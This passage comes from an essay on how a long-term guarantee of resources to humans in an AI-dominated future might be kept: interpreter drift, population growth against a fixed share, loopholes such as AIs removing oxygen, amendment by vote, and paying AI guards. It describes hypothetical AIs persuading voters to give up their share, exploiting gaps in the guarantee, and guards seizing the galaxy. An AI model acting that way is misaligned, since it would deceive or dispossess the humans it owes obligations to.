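2. An earlier version of the system, given a fair summary of its reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule that should never be broken.
3. Its verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

If the founders had never thought about scanned brains, none of these signs would show what they meant by "human". Fresh copies of the original interpreter might disagree about whether scanned brains count. An institution could then adopt whichever answer it liked without drifting by its own standards.

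A fixed share also shrinks for each person as the population grows. Suppose eight billion people own one galaxy of 100 billion stars, all as bright as the Sun, and each person uses as much energy as people do on average now. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would need the galaxy's entire output after about 5,700 years. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but if the galaxy gave only a tenth as much energy, people would reach that point just 230 years sooner. They would run short well before then, because in 5,700 years they could reach only a small part of a large galaxy.

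If humanity's share grew with the population, population growth would reduce the AIs' share. If each person had a right to one quadrillionth of all resources, the middle level in Bostrom and Shulman's proposal, the same growth would give humans a claim to everything within about 1,200 years. The AIs would insist on a limit long before then. A cap on the total share would let humans decide how many children to have, but a cap on the number of people might give the AIs that decision.

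New kinds of resource could fall outside the guarantee. In old English and American law, owning land meant owning the space above it up to the sky. In 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court said this doctrine had no place in the modern world because it would make every flight a trespass. The court still ruled that a farmer whose chickens had panicked under low-flying military aircraft was owed compensation. He won because the flights made his land less usable, a harm that judges could recognise.

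A reader commenting on Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines a worse case. Nobody owns the air, and oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so the AIs might vote to remove the oxygen, subsidise the people already alive who needed it, and make everyone born later pay the market price. Humans would still own all the land they had before. A guarantee of whatever people need to live well would cover oxygen, but it would leave far more open to interpretation than a guarantee of specific stars.

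Someone therefore needs the power to amend the guarantee, and the safest choice for humans would be to require their own consent. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. But the definition of a human would then also determine who could vote. If scanned brains counted as human, they could outnumber everyone else and vote to change the guarantee. AIs might also persuade voters to give up their share. Requiring two votes several years apart would help, since the shift in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within months.

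### Paying each generation to keep the promise

Hanson doubts that fixing values is the right aim. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems would always have benign values and build only successors that shared them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that even attempting such a proof would require strict control over every later generation. He would rather have the law firmly enforce retirement and bequest contracts, which let older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties.

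If humans paid one generation of AIs to guard their galaxy, the guards would one day depend on newer AIs to honour contracts with them, as in Assadi's argument about property. So if contracts with humans and contracts between AIs are part of the same legal practice, each generation has a reason to enforce both, even if its values are completely different from the previous generation's. Hanson expects descendants to hesitate before breaking such contracts, for fear that other contracts would start to fail too.

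The retraining experiments give some support to Hanson's doubts about fixed values, because a value can fade as soon as a trainer stops protecting it. Contracts can survive this drift as long as each generation still needs them. But they, like Assadi's argument, would offer little protection against a single dominant AI, whereas Forethought's longest time spans require one institution to dominate. Hanson says his approach isn't guaranteed to work in every scenario.

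Humans who owned a galaxy of 100 billion stars could pay guards for thousands of years. If they gave the guards 0.1% of their remaining stars each year and gained nothing in return, they would have about 37 billion stars left after 1,000 years and about 200 after 20,000. But the guards could take the whole galaxy, so a payment of 100 million stars in the first year would not be enough by itself to keep them loyal.
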